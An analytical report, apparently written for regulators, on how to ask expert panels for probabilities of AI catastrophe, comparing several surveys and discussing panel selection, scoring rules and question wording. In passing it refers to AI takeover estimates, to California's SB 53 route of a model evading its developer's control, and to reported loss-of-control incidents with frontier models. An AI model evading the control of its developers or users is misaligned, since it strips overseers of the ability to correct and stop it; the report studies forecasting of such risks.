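The Delphi study's forecasts covered September 2025 to September 2030, and LEAP's forecasts for its nearest date covered a similar period, from mid-2026 to 2030. When two forecasts cover very different periods, it helps to convert each into a yearly risk.

If the yearly risk is h, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. This must equal 1 − P, where P is the probability of the event happening at some point in the T years. Rearranging gives:

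h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For example, LEAP's experts gave 2% for the 24.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2050. The 24.5th root of 0.98 is about 0.9992, so the yearly risk is about 0.08%. Doing the same for the other medians gives:

| Period from mid-2026 to the end of | Years | Overall | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.5 | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2050 | 24.5 | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.21% |
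| 2100 | 74.5 | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.14% |

The overall figures imply a nearly constant risk of roughly 1 in 1,300 per year. This is a little odd, because AI will presumably be far more capable in 2045 than in 2027. The experts may expect safeguards to improve at about the same pace, or they may have started with a rough sense of the risk and scaled it to the length of time each question covered, which is easy to do when answering three similar questions in a row. We can't tell which explanation is right from the medians alone.

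Converting forecasts to yearly risk can also reverse a comparison. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, a period of eight and a half years, while LEAP's figure was 0.3% over four and a half years. The total fell slightly, but the yearly risk rose from about 0.04% to 0.07%. The two groups were different people, so this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became more worried.

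The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. When it isn't, h is a kind of average and doesn't show which years are dangerous. Over short periods, h is also sensitive to vague dates. If some panellists took "by 2030" to mean 1 January of that year, their 0.3% implies a yearly risk of 0.09%.

Organisers can avoid the conversion by asking about a single year. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. This works well for events with a yearly risk of a few per cent. For an AI catastrophe, people would have to choose between numbers like 0.07% and 0.04%, which few can do with any confidence, so it is probably better to ask about a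 longer period and convert the answers.

### The scenario

The 21.5% is a conditional forecast. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to assume "business as usual", meaning that organisations and governments continue their existing practices but take no further measures against AI risks. The experts also answered for a world with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and their mean for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. The organisers kept the description of these efforts short because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor the answers. They accept that the experts probably imagined different policies.

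LEAP's overall medians are not conditional on either of these scenarios. Panellists who expect governments to act have already allowed for that in their forecasts. The comparable Delphi figure is therefore between 12% and 21.5%, depending on how much action one expects.

LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios describe technological progress and do not cover policy. The institute describes the difference between them as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. An official already convinced that progress will be rapid should use the rapid column and ignore the overall figures. One who is unsure has to multiply the risk in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and add up the results. This requires a probability for every scenario, including the moderate one between slow and rapid, and LEAP's first attempt to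 collect scenario forecasts went slightly wrong.

### Who decides whether it happened

In the first wave, the institute asked experts which scenario the world would most resemble in 2030. No statistic would settle this, so LEAP's own panellists were to vote on it in 2030. The question asked what percentage of them would choose each scenario. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these predicted vote shares as the probabilities of each scenario.

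The percentages forecasters gave for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios are predicted shares of a vote. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 23% for rapid. Reading that answer as a probability would wrongly suggest that the forecaster gives rapid progress nearly a one-in-four chance. After readers pointed out the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its announcement. The data still don't provide the weights needed to combine the slow and rapid columns.

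Later wording was clearer. In the eighth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the question about the arrival of artificial general intelligence depended on whether more than half of the panellists would agree that it had arrived. People can give an ordinary probability for that, but they are then forecasting the opinion of a particular group, which might change if its membership does.

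The answer to even an apparently factual question can depend on one word. In the ninth wave, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this didn't count as restricting an "initial" release because the models were already out, though many people would call it a government restricting an AI release.

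That ruling follows the wording and was possible only because the wording was specific. After an AI catastrophe, the deaths would be easy enough to establish, but people would argue about the cause. The organisers should therefore name the judges in advance and tell them what standard of proof to apply.

### Comparing the two panels again

LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion matches the Delphi study better than LEAP's question about catastrophe does, because it has the same financial threshold as the study. But LEAP's 62% covers the period to 2050, and converting it to a figure for about five years requires knowing how soon the experts expect the event.

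The institute says that both groups gave 50% odds of such an event happening by 2035, conditional on one occurring. It then says that both gave a one-in-four chance of one by 2031, without repeating the condition. The probability by 2031 is about 16% (a quarter of 62%) if the condition still applies, and 25% if it doesn't.

The conditional reading fits better. Half of 62% is 31%, so on the other reading the probability would reach 25% by 2031 and then rise only six points in the next four years, which would be a strange forecast for a technology that is still advancing. The condition may also have been that the event happens at any time, including after 2050. The 2031 probability would then be a quarter of some number between 62% and 100%, which again gives between 16% and 25%. For superforecasters, the range is about 18% to 25%.

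So the seventyfold gap shrinks to less than twofold. The Delphi study's 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, and LEAP's figure falls inside it or just below. Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with public forecasting platforms and find them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". This is a generous standard, since even 3% is within an order of magnitude of 21.5%.

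The match is partly luck, though, because the differences between the two questions are unlikely to cancel exactly. LEAP's question counts events with as few as 50 deaths, from any use of AI, which should make its figure higher. The Delphi question covers a single category of risk, which should make its figure lower, but it also counts political harms and losses that build up gradually, and it assumes that nobody takes further precautions, both of which should raise it.

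The Delphi figure is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas LEAP's figures are medians. Multiplying LEAP's two medians adds another error, because the panellist with the median answer on whether the event will happen may not have the median answer on when. The institute could remove this error by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

This is enough to reject the idea that one panel thinks AI is seventy times more dangerous than the other, but it doesn't show that the panels agree. Finding out whether they do would require asking both the same question.

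### Matching a legal definition

A regulator will usually want a probability for the harm that its own law describes. SB 53, as California enacted it in 2025, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property. A developer's frontier model, meaning one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power, must contribute materially to the harm in one of three ways:

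- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law leaves out harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful activity by the federal government.

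LEAP's 62% can't serve as an upper or lower bound on the probability of the catastrophe that SB 53 defines. Both definitions involve 50 people, but SB 53 is broader in some respects, since it also counts serious injuries and its financial threshold is a hundred times lower. It is narrower in the causes it covers. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, with military systems next. A hospital or power grid failure caused by an accidental AI error would count under LEAP's question but probably wouldn't fit any of the three routes in SB 53, and SB 53 exempts lawful American military operations.

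The law also has no end date, no scenario and no figure for how probable a "foreseeable and material" risk has to be. The organisers have to supply the first two themselves. A usable question might be:

> What is the probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, at least one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, with a frontier model materially contributing in one of the three ways that SB 53 lists?

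The organisers should give the panellists the statutory definitions and exclusions, and tell them to allow for whatever laws and safeguards they expect. They could appoint three people with experience of investigating accidents to decide the outcome by majority vote before the end of 2032. Separate questions about casualties, money and each of the three routes would be useful, because a regulator would respond differently to a bioweapon and a billion-dollar theft. The panellists must still give their own probability of at least one incident of any kind, since these categories may overlap.

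SB 53 addresses the risk from each developer's own models, so the organisers would need to ask the question separately about each developer by name.

The organisers should also keep LEAP's question about the death of more than 10% of humanity, word for word, in the same survey. This would connect the new panel's answers to an existing series, and a large difference on that question would suggest that the panels differ in more than the wording of their other questions. If California later changes a threshold, they should ask the old and new versions together at least once to measure how much of any change in the answers comes from the new wording.

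## Choosing the panel

Answers to the same question can vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example. Before an event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers from which they had adapted the question. Many people in the audience had presumably come because the subject already worried them, though the wording also differed slightly, the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

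A regulator would not appoint an event audience as its panel, but any panel includes only people who agreed to join. People who refused may have different views on the probability of AI catastrophe, which is what the organisers want to measure.

### The same risk, put to different people

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) documents the 2023 survey unusually well. The researchers wrote to everyone they could find who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. Their invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people replied. Each person got one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

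In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading people in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees a similar question. They published the answers of the 59 who consented, but did not report a response rate. In 2022, Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record in online competitions, had estimated the probability of an AI takeover. The survey figures below are medians.

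| Who answered | Date | Answers | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 (15% response to the whole survey) | AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 655 (same survey) | The same, "within the next 100 years" | 5% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 661 (same survey) | The same, through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% |
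| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | "Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | 25% |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | One team | AI takeover | 25% |

The researchers were randomly assigned different versions of the question, so their answers show how much the wording matters. Adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5%. Asking about loss of control doubled it to 10%, which is illogical, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster. The researchers' and the summit's estimates differ by a factor of five, even though the summit's question covers a shorter period.

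Some of that gap exists because the questions covered different events. The summit's question did not mention AI, so its 25% covers every cause, and one attendee wrote that most of their probability came from dangers such as nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert's figure for extinction from any cause was twice the AI experts' figure for extinction from AI. If the same ratio held at the summit, the attendees' median for AI alone would be about 12%, still more than double the researchers'. Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, and one put the probability of extinction itself below 10%.

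The summit's organisers acknowledged an obvious explanation, which is that most people who work on existential risk have already concluded that it deserves their attention. The passage of time is a weaker explanation. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 5% four years later, so there is no sign that everyone was becoming more worried.

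Samotsvety's 25% for AI takeover is harder to explain this way. Its members and the tournament's superforecasters both had good forecasting records, yet that same year the superforecasters gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2.13% chance. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a takeover need not kill anyone, and a small team whose members chose to work together doesn't represent good forecasters in general. Still, a commissioner who assumes that proven forecasters will be sceptical about AI could be wrong by a factor of ten.

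Other polls measure researchers' attitudes to AI rather than the probability of catastrophe, so their results aren't comparable. In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the opposite. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and only 3% gave priority to existential risks (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is consistent with a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, because a researcher can believe in a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

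Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can share that policy preference whether they put the risk at 1% or 20%. The Clark Center, which regularly polls panels of economists, took up the subject of AI in September 2026. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) opens with "P(doom)", but its poll question is about the danger that the AI investment boom poses to the economy. Economists are probably the right people to answer that question, but the table can't include their answers because they aren't estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

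### Who agrees to take part

In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyone who had attended gave 10% for some risk and everyone else gave 1%. The experts' mean would be 4.8% and the superforecasters' 1.8%. The two groups would seem to disagree by a factor of more than two and a half, although expertise had made no difference at all. (Both medians would be 1% in this example, but real answers are more spread out, so the medians would differ too.)

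These ties don't prove bias, because a person who concludes that AI might kill everyone has good reason to seek out others working on the problem. Organisers who excluded everyone with such ties would partly be excluding people for reaching that conclusion.

Sceptics also self-select. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers on the 2023 survey's mailing list. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

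Grace and colleagues tried to prevent both kinds of selection. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they paid $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defends the result in its *FAQ*. About 95% of the people who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. People who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample, and they are unlikely to have taken part to spread alarm.

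Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. (Readers should ignore a more dramatic figure in the paper, that 71% of this group gave more than 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome. The paper also gives the group's median for that outcome as 5%, and both can't be right.)

All this is good evidence about the people who opened the survey, but 85% of those who received an invitation never answered. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, a chance of at least 5%. Let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents who gave at least 5%, and q the share of non-respondents who would have done so. The share among everyone who received an invitation is then:

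rp + (1 − r)q

With a 15% response rate, and 58% of respondents putting the probability of catastrophe at 5% or more, most of the whole population would give 5% or more only if over about 49% of non-respondents would. If non-respondents were ten percentage points less likely than respondents to give 5% or more, the median for the whole population would be below 5%. It might still be 3% or 4%, which would also be worrying. But the claim that a typical AI researcher gives at least 5% depends on non-respondents being much like the people who replied.

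Grace and colleagues used public data to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, women 66% and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. The shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on the results, since they and the academics gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. But this kind of comparison can't show whether more worried academics were more likely to reply than less worried ones with similar careers. The problem is worse for the UCL survey, whose response rate AI Impacts puts at 4%.

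### Technical knowledge and forecasting skill

Choosing people by their forecasting record avoids some of this self-selection, because superforecasters earned their title before anyone asked them about AI. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that superforecasters kept their lead for several years, so it wasn't just luck. But their record is mostly on geopolitics. This includes the minority who, as Murphy and colleagues explain, qualified through Good Judgment Open, a continuing online tournament. The selection doesn't test whether someone can judge if a new training method will make a model safer.

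AI researchers have the opposite weakness. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents have no known unusual skill at forecasting, and the answers support this. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For every occupation, the equivalent date was 2116. The instructions differed a little, but a 69-year gap between two such similar questions is hard to defend.

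A commissioner can recruit both superforecasters and experts and publish each group's answers separately. Merging the groups makes the result depend on how many of each happened to join.

### Rules for recruitment

Random sampling from a published list stops organisers from favouring people who agree with them, and makes clear whom the panel represents. Such lists are easy to find. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on a survey from 2012 and 2013 that used the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and, separately, the 100 most cited authors in AI, with replacements for those who had died. But many researchers on a list will never have thought seriously about catastrophe. Personal invitations can reach people who have, but whoever sends them can shape the result. A sensible compromise is to draw most of the panel at random and publish the invited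 members' answers separately.

At a 15% response rate, a panel of 100 requires about 670 invitations. It would probably require many more if members had to work for hours every month, and the organisers couldn't hide the panel's subject from them for long. To measure the resulting selection bias, the organisers could first send a large random sample a short paid survey on the future of AI, with catastrophe as one of several questions, and only then invite the respondents to join the panel. Comparing the survey answers of those who joined with the answers of those who declined would show whether worried people were more willing to join.

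Quotas by field prevent one profession from dominating the panel. Machine-learning researchers may know best what a model could do, but biosecurity experts are better judges of whether a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity. People with government experience are willing to answer too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) included 111 national security experts, nearly a quarter of whom had served in government for 20 years or more. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the institute's announcement, reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. A regulator can't derive a probability from that figure, because each person had their own threshold.

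Quotas by opinion would be a mistake, because organisers who recruited equal numbers of worried and unworried people would largely determine the panel's median forecast in advance.

Payment brings in people who don't care enough about AI risk to answer an unpaid survey. Grace and colleagues first offered $50 to a random 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered payment to everyone. But $50 probably means more to a student than to a professor, which may be one reason highly cited researchers replied less often. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more and measuring the effect. If more of them replied and their median was the same, self-selection would probably be weak. A lower median would suggest that surveys offering less money had overstated researchers' concern.

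Deciding whether to admit developers' employees is harder, because they know most about unreleased models and also have most at stake. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from frontier developers and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI would start improving itself explosively. Perhaps the developers' staff had seen evidence that the academics hadn't, or perhaps people who expect explosive progress are keener to work for developers. Excluding the staff would be right if only the second explanation were true, but would throw away information if the first were.

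A financial stake doesn't reliably push estimates down either. Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction while working at Anthropic, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, as giving at least 10% and calling it "ridiculously high". But some of the most worried people leave. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) mentions that a colleague of the researcher had resigned over similar concerns. A panel of only current employees will miss such people, so panels should recruit former employees too.

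The organisers should probably admit developers' staff, make them declare their shares and publish the median with and without their answers. If 15 members of a panel of 100 work for developers and all give higher answers than everyone else, leaving them out moves the median down by seven or eight places in the ranking. That matters only if the middle answers are far enough apart. On questions that compare named developers, the organisers should leave out the staff of every developer, since an employee has an interest in a competitor's score too. Employees could still write explanations for the other panel members to read. Researchers at safety organisations should also declare their interests, because their grants depend on people taking the risk seriously.

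Organisers should name their funders for the same reason. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports much of the work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little need to please anyone, and that much of the funding went to respondents to reduce bias. This is a good answer to the charge of rigging the results, but funders are more likely to exert influence by choosing which surveys to support, which is harder to detect from any single survey. The Institute for Security and Technology worked with the Future of Life Institute and had its support. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, so readers will want to know about the connection even if every answer was sincere.

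A sponsor's name may also affect who replies. In 2022, AI Impacts tried different combinations of logos on its invitations and got response rates of 8% to 9% with all of them. The logos could still have attracted different people in similar numbers.

Finally, the organisers have to choose between keeping the same members and drawing a new sample for each wave. Keeping the same members makes it much easier to detect a change of opinion. Suppose each wave has n people, the answers have standard deviation σ, and c is the correlation between people's answers in consecutive waves. The standard error of the change in the mean is σ√(2/n) with new samples and σ√(2(1 − c)/n) with the same people. If c is 0.8, a fixed panel estimates the change as precisely as new samples five times its size. Participants in the tournament hardly changed their answers in four months, so a correlation that high is plausible.

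A standing panel can also respond to events. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, lead author of the national security survey, said that recent loss-of-control incidents with frontier models all happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results. A standing panel could have answered the same question again a month later. But members drop out, and those who stay may be reluctant to change their earlier answers. Replacing perhaps a fifth of the panel each year with people drawn at random from the same lists would limit both problems, provided the organisers also report the change among continuing members.

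### A test of independence

A commissioner can ask these questions about any panel, including its own:

1. **Can an outsider find out whom the organisers invited, how many refused and how many left?** AI Impacts published this for its 2023 survey. Without it, nobody can tell how selective the panel is.
2. **What do the organisers know about the opinions of people who refused?** Age, sex and job title are a poor substitute. A short survey before recruitment is better.
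3. **Does the median change by more than a factor of two without the people who have a stake in the answer?** The organisers should try this first without developers' staff and shareholders, and then without people whose work depends on concern about AI risk. A change of wording alone doubled the AI researchers' median, so smaller movements mean little. If the change is larger, the regulator should use both figures.
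4. **Have any panellists seen important evidence that did not come from a developer?** If none have, the panel may be free of developers' control and still repeat their mistakes.
5. **Could a developer or funder have changed the question, removed a panellist or stopped publication?** If so, the regulator should treat the result as that organisation's own estimate.

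## Eliciting, scoring and combining the answers

Organisers have to give panel members a reason to think hard and report what they really believe. Forecasting tournaments usually do this by promising money or status to the most accurate forecasters. That requires a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule should be "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting the probability they actually believe.

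### Why ordinary scoring fails

The two best-known proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments on threats to humanity, writes them as follows, where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened:

Brier score = 2(1 − f)²

Logarithmic score = ln f

A perfect forecast scores 0 under both rules. The worst Brier score is 2, while the logarithmic score can fall without limit.

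If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, their expected Brier score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which simplifies to 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so reporting p gives the best expected score. For rare events, however, reporting a different small probability barely worsens it. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. Someone who believed the first figure and reported the second would worsen their expected score by 0.000023, or about one cent if each Brier point were worth $500.

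The two forecasts would score as follows:

| Outcome by 2030 | Brier, 0.35% | Brier, 0.01% | Logarithmic, 0.35% | Logarithmic, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.00002 | 0.00000002 | −0.0035 | −0.0001 |
| Catastrophe | 1.986 | 1.9996 | −5.7 | −9.2 |

If the catastrophe happened, the higher forecast would have a Brier score less than 1% better than the lower one, even though it gave the event 35 times the probability. The logarithmic scores would be much further apart, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends logarithmic scoring partly for this reason. However, anyone who answers zero and is wrong scores minus infinity under this rule and can never recover. Organisers may think that fair, but they should warn forecasters beforehand.

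Some scholars would penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because they consider missing a real threat the worse mistake. The proposal argues against this, with good reason. Forecasters would have an incentive to report higher probabilities than they believed, and a regulator who received a figure of 2% couldn't tell how much of it was exaggeration. The regulator can itself decide which mistake is worse when it chooses how to respond to the risk.

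Neither rule solves the main problem, which is that the likeliest outcome carries almost no information. Imagine a regulator who thinks in 2022 that the experts' 0.35% and the superforecasters' 0.01% are equally likely to be right. If 2030 passes without an AI catastrophe, the probability that the superforecasters were right becomes:

0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.9965) ≈ 50.1%

The regulator has waited eight years and learned practically nothing. It would take about 680 unrelated questions with the same two forecasts, all ending without a catastrophe, to favour the superforecasters by ten to one. Waiting longer on the one question that matters doesn't help much either. The groups' medians for 2100 were 12% and 2.13%, and an uneventful century would move the regulator only from 50% to about 53%. (A catastrophe by 2030 would favour the experts by 35 to one, but by then nobody would be much interested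 in the scores.)

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying people for something the organisers can check at once. The steps are:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records who care about being right.
2. Divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
3. Ask each forecaster to predict the other team's median forecast.
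4. Pay each forecaster a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their prediction and that median.

People who are trying to give the same answer but can't communicate need an obvious one to choose. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the obvious choice is the most accurate answer.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues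 assume that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, and that everyone who does the work expects other diligent people to reach the same answer.

That last assumption is a strong one for AI catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts debated for four months, and their median probabilities of catastrophe by 2100 still differed by a factor of about six. A diligent forecaster who knows this has to guess which kind of people are on the other team.

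The usual objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards guessing the consensus. The mathematical model in the paper avoids this because each forecaster has a private piece of evidence and no prior opinion, so their best guess about the others' average is the same as their best guess about the truth. Real panellists have also read many of the same things. Suppose a forecaster's honest estimate would put weight w on private evidence and 1 − w on some published figure that everyone knows. If a share r of the forecaster's motivation comes from matching the others, and the rest from being right, the weight on private evidence in the forecast they submit falls to:

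(1 − r)w / (1 − rw)

When w is one half and r is 0.8, this is one sixth. Each panellist moves towards the published figure because they expect the others to, so the panellists' answers agree more closely than their beliefs do.

Karger and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Their example is a forecaster who finds a useful article in an uncommon language but would score better by ignoring it if the other team won't have seen it. They recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for obscure articles, but it wouldn't work for confidential test results that only a developer's employee can see. Reciprocal scoring would then discourage the employee from using those results, even though access to them was the reason for recruiting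 the employee.

The paper also discusses the risk that forecasters will be lazy, adjust for biases they expect in others, or agree on answers with a friend on the other team. Its remedies include choosing people with good records, requiring visible contributions to the discussion, keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

### The evidence for reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions on matters such as covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy under the Brier score. Another, the reciprocal group, competed for the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third group received the same number of prizes by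 lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The superforecasters did better than all three groups, at −0.87.

People who predicted the superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people who predicted the events. But those superforecasters were themselves competing on accuracy, on questions that resolved within a month, so their forecasts were judged against actual outcomes. No group in the tournament had its forecasts for 2100 judged this way.

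The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group on a second measure, which also counted forecasters' 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles. This measure compared every percentile directly with the true value, so it penalised people for giving wide ranges that honestly reflected their uncertainty. It therefore can't really show whether reciprocal scoring is weaker for extreme outcomes.

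The second study was closer to what a regulator would want. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted how many Americans would die of covid on the existing course and under 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams never communicated with each other, but they ranked the policies in much the same order by predicted lives saved in 2020 (rank correlation 0.83).

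Their forecasts of the death toll were much too low. The pooled median was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when the actual figure was just under 379,000, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. The two teams had agreed with each other and made the same mistake. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* concedes that agreement between teams may just reflect shared misconceptions. A regulator should therefore treat such agreement as evidence that the procedure gives repeatable answers, and look elsewhere for evidence that the answers are right.

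In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed it said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average gap between report and belief at 15%, which is small compared with the sixfold difference between groups in the tournament. The gap might be larger on a question where people had stronger views about what others would say. Hadshar also mentions evidence that people who predict others' answers well are more accurate on short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones.

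The simplest protection is to copy the tournament, paying panellists for predicting the other group's median but publishing their own probabilities as the panel's estimate. Panellists then have no financial reason to distort their own probabilities, but they also earn nothing for getting them right.

### Forecasts about a policy

The covid study also dealt with a problem for any regulator who asks whether a rule would reduce the risk. Karger and colleagues point out that subtracting the probability of catastrophe if the government adopts the rule from the probability if it doesn't can give a badly misleading estimate of the rule's effect. Governments were more likely to require masks where the epidemic was severe, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mask mandate than without one and still be convinced that masks save lives.

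The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will prove dangerous. If it does, the panellist puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% without a licensing rule and 5% with one. If AI proves fairly safe, the probabilities are 0.1% and 0.05%. The rule halves the risk in both cases. But the panellist also thinks the government has an 80% chance of adopting the rule if AI proves dangerous and only a 10% chance if it doesn't. The correct conditional forecasts are then about 3.4% with the rule and 0.6% without it, so the rule seems to make catastrophe more than five times as likely.

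The paper's remedy is to tell forecasters to assume that the government introduces the policy immediately, with everything else as it is now. The policy's existence then gives them no information about how dangerous AI has turned out to be. In the example, the forecasts become 1.04% with the policy and 2.08% without it.

### Predictions that look like probabilities

Organisers who ask panellists to predict other people's answers can easily publish the wrong quantity. Murphy and colleagues did this when they reported LEAP's predicted vote shares as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) helped to prompt a correction, but readers still couldn't tell what the panellists had in mind when they answered.

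The scoring rule makes this worse. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The panellist's best answer is the average, 26%, if the organisers score the predicted share by squared error, and the median, 10%, if they score it by absolute error. Neither is the 20% that a regulator would want to know. Few experts will work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one LEAP forecaster later admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability. The published averages may therefore mix predicted vote shares with probabilities.

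The institute had a sensible reason to ask about votes, which it can count and score. It could have kept that advantage by first asking panellists for their own probability of each scenario, unscored, and then for the probability that most of the panel would choose that scenario. A report should also print the exact question beside each resulting number so that readers can catch this kind of mistake.

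### Very small probabilities

The format in which panellists answer can matter far more than how the organisers score the answers. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 American college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. They then showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

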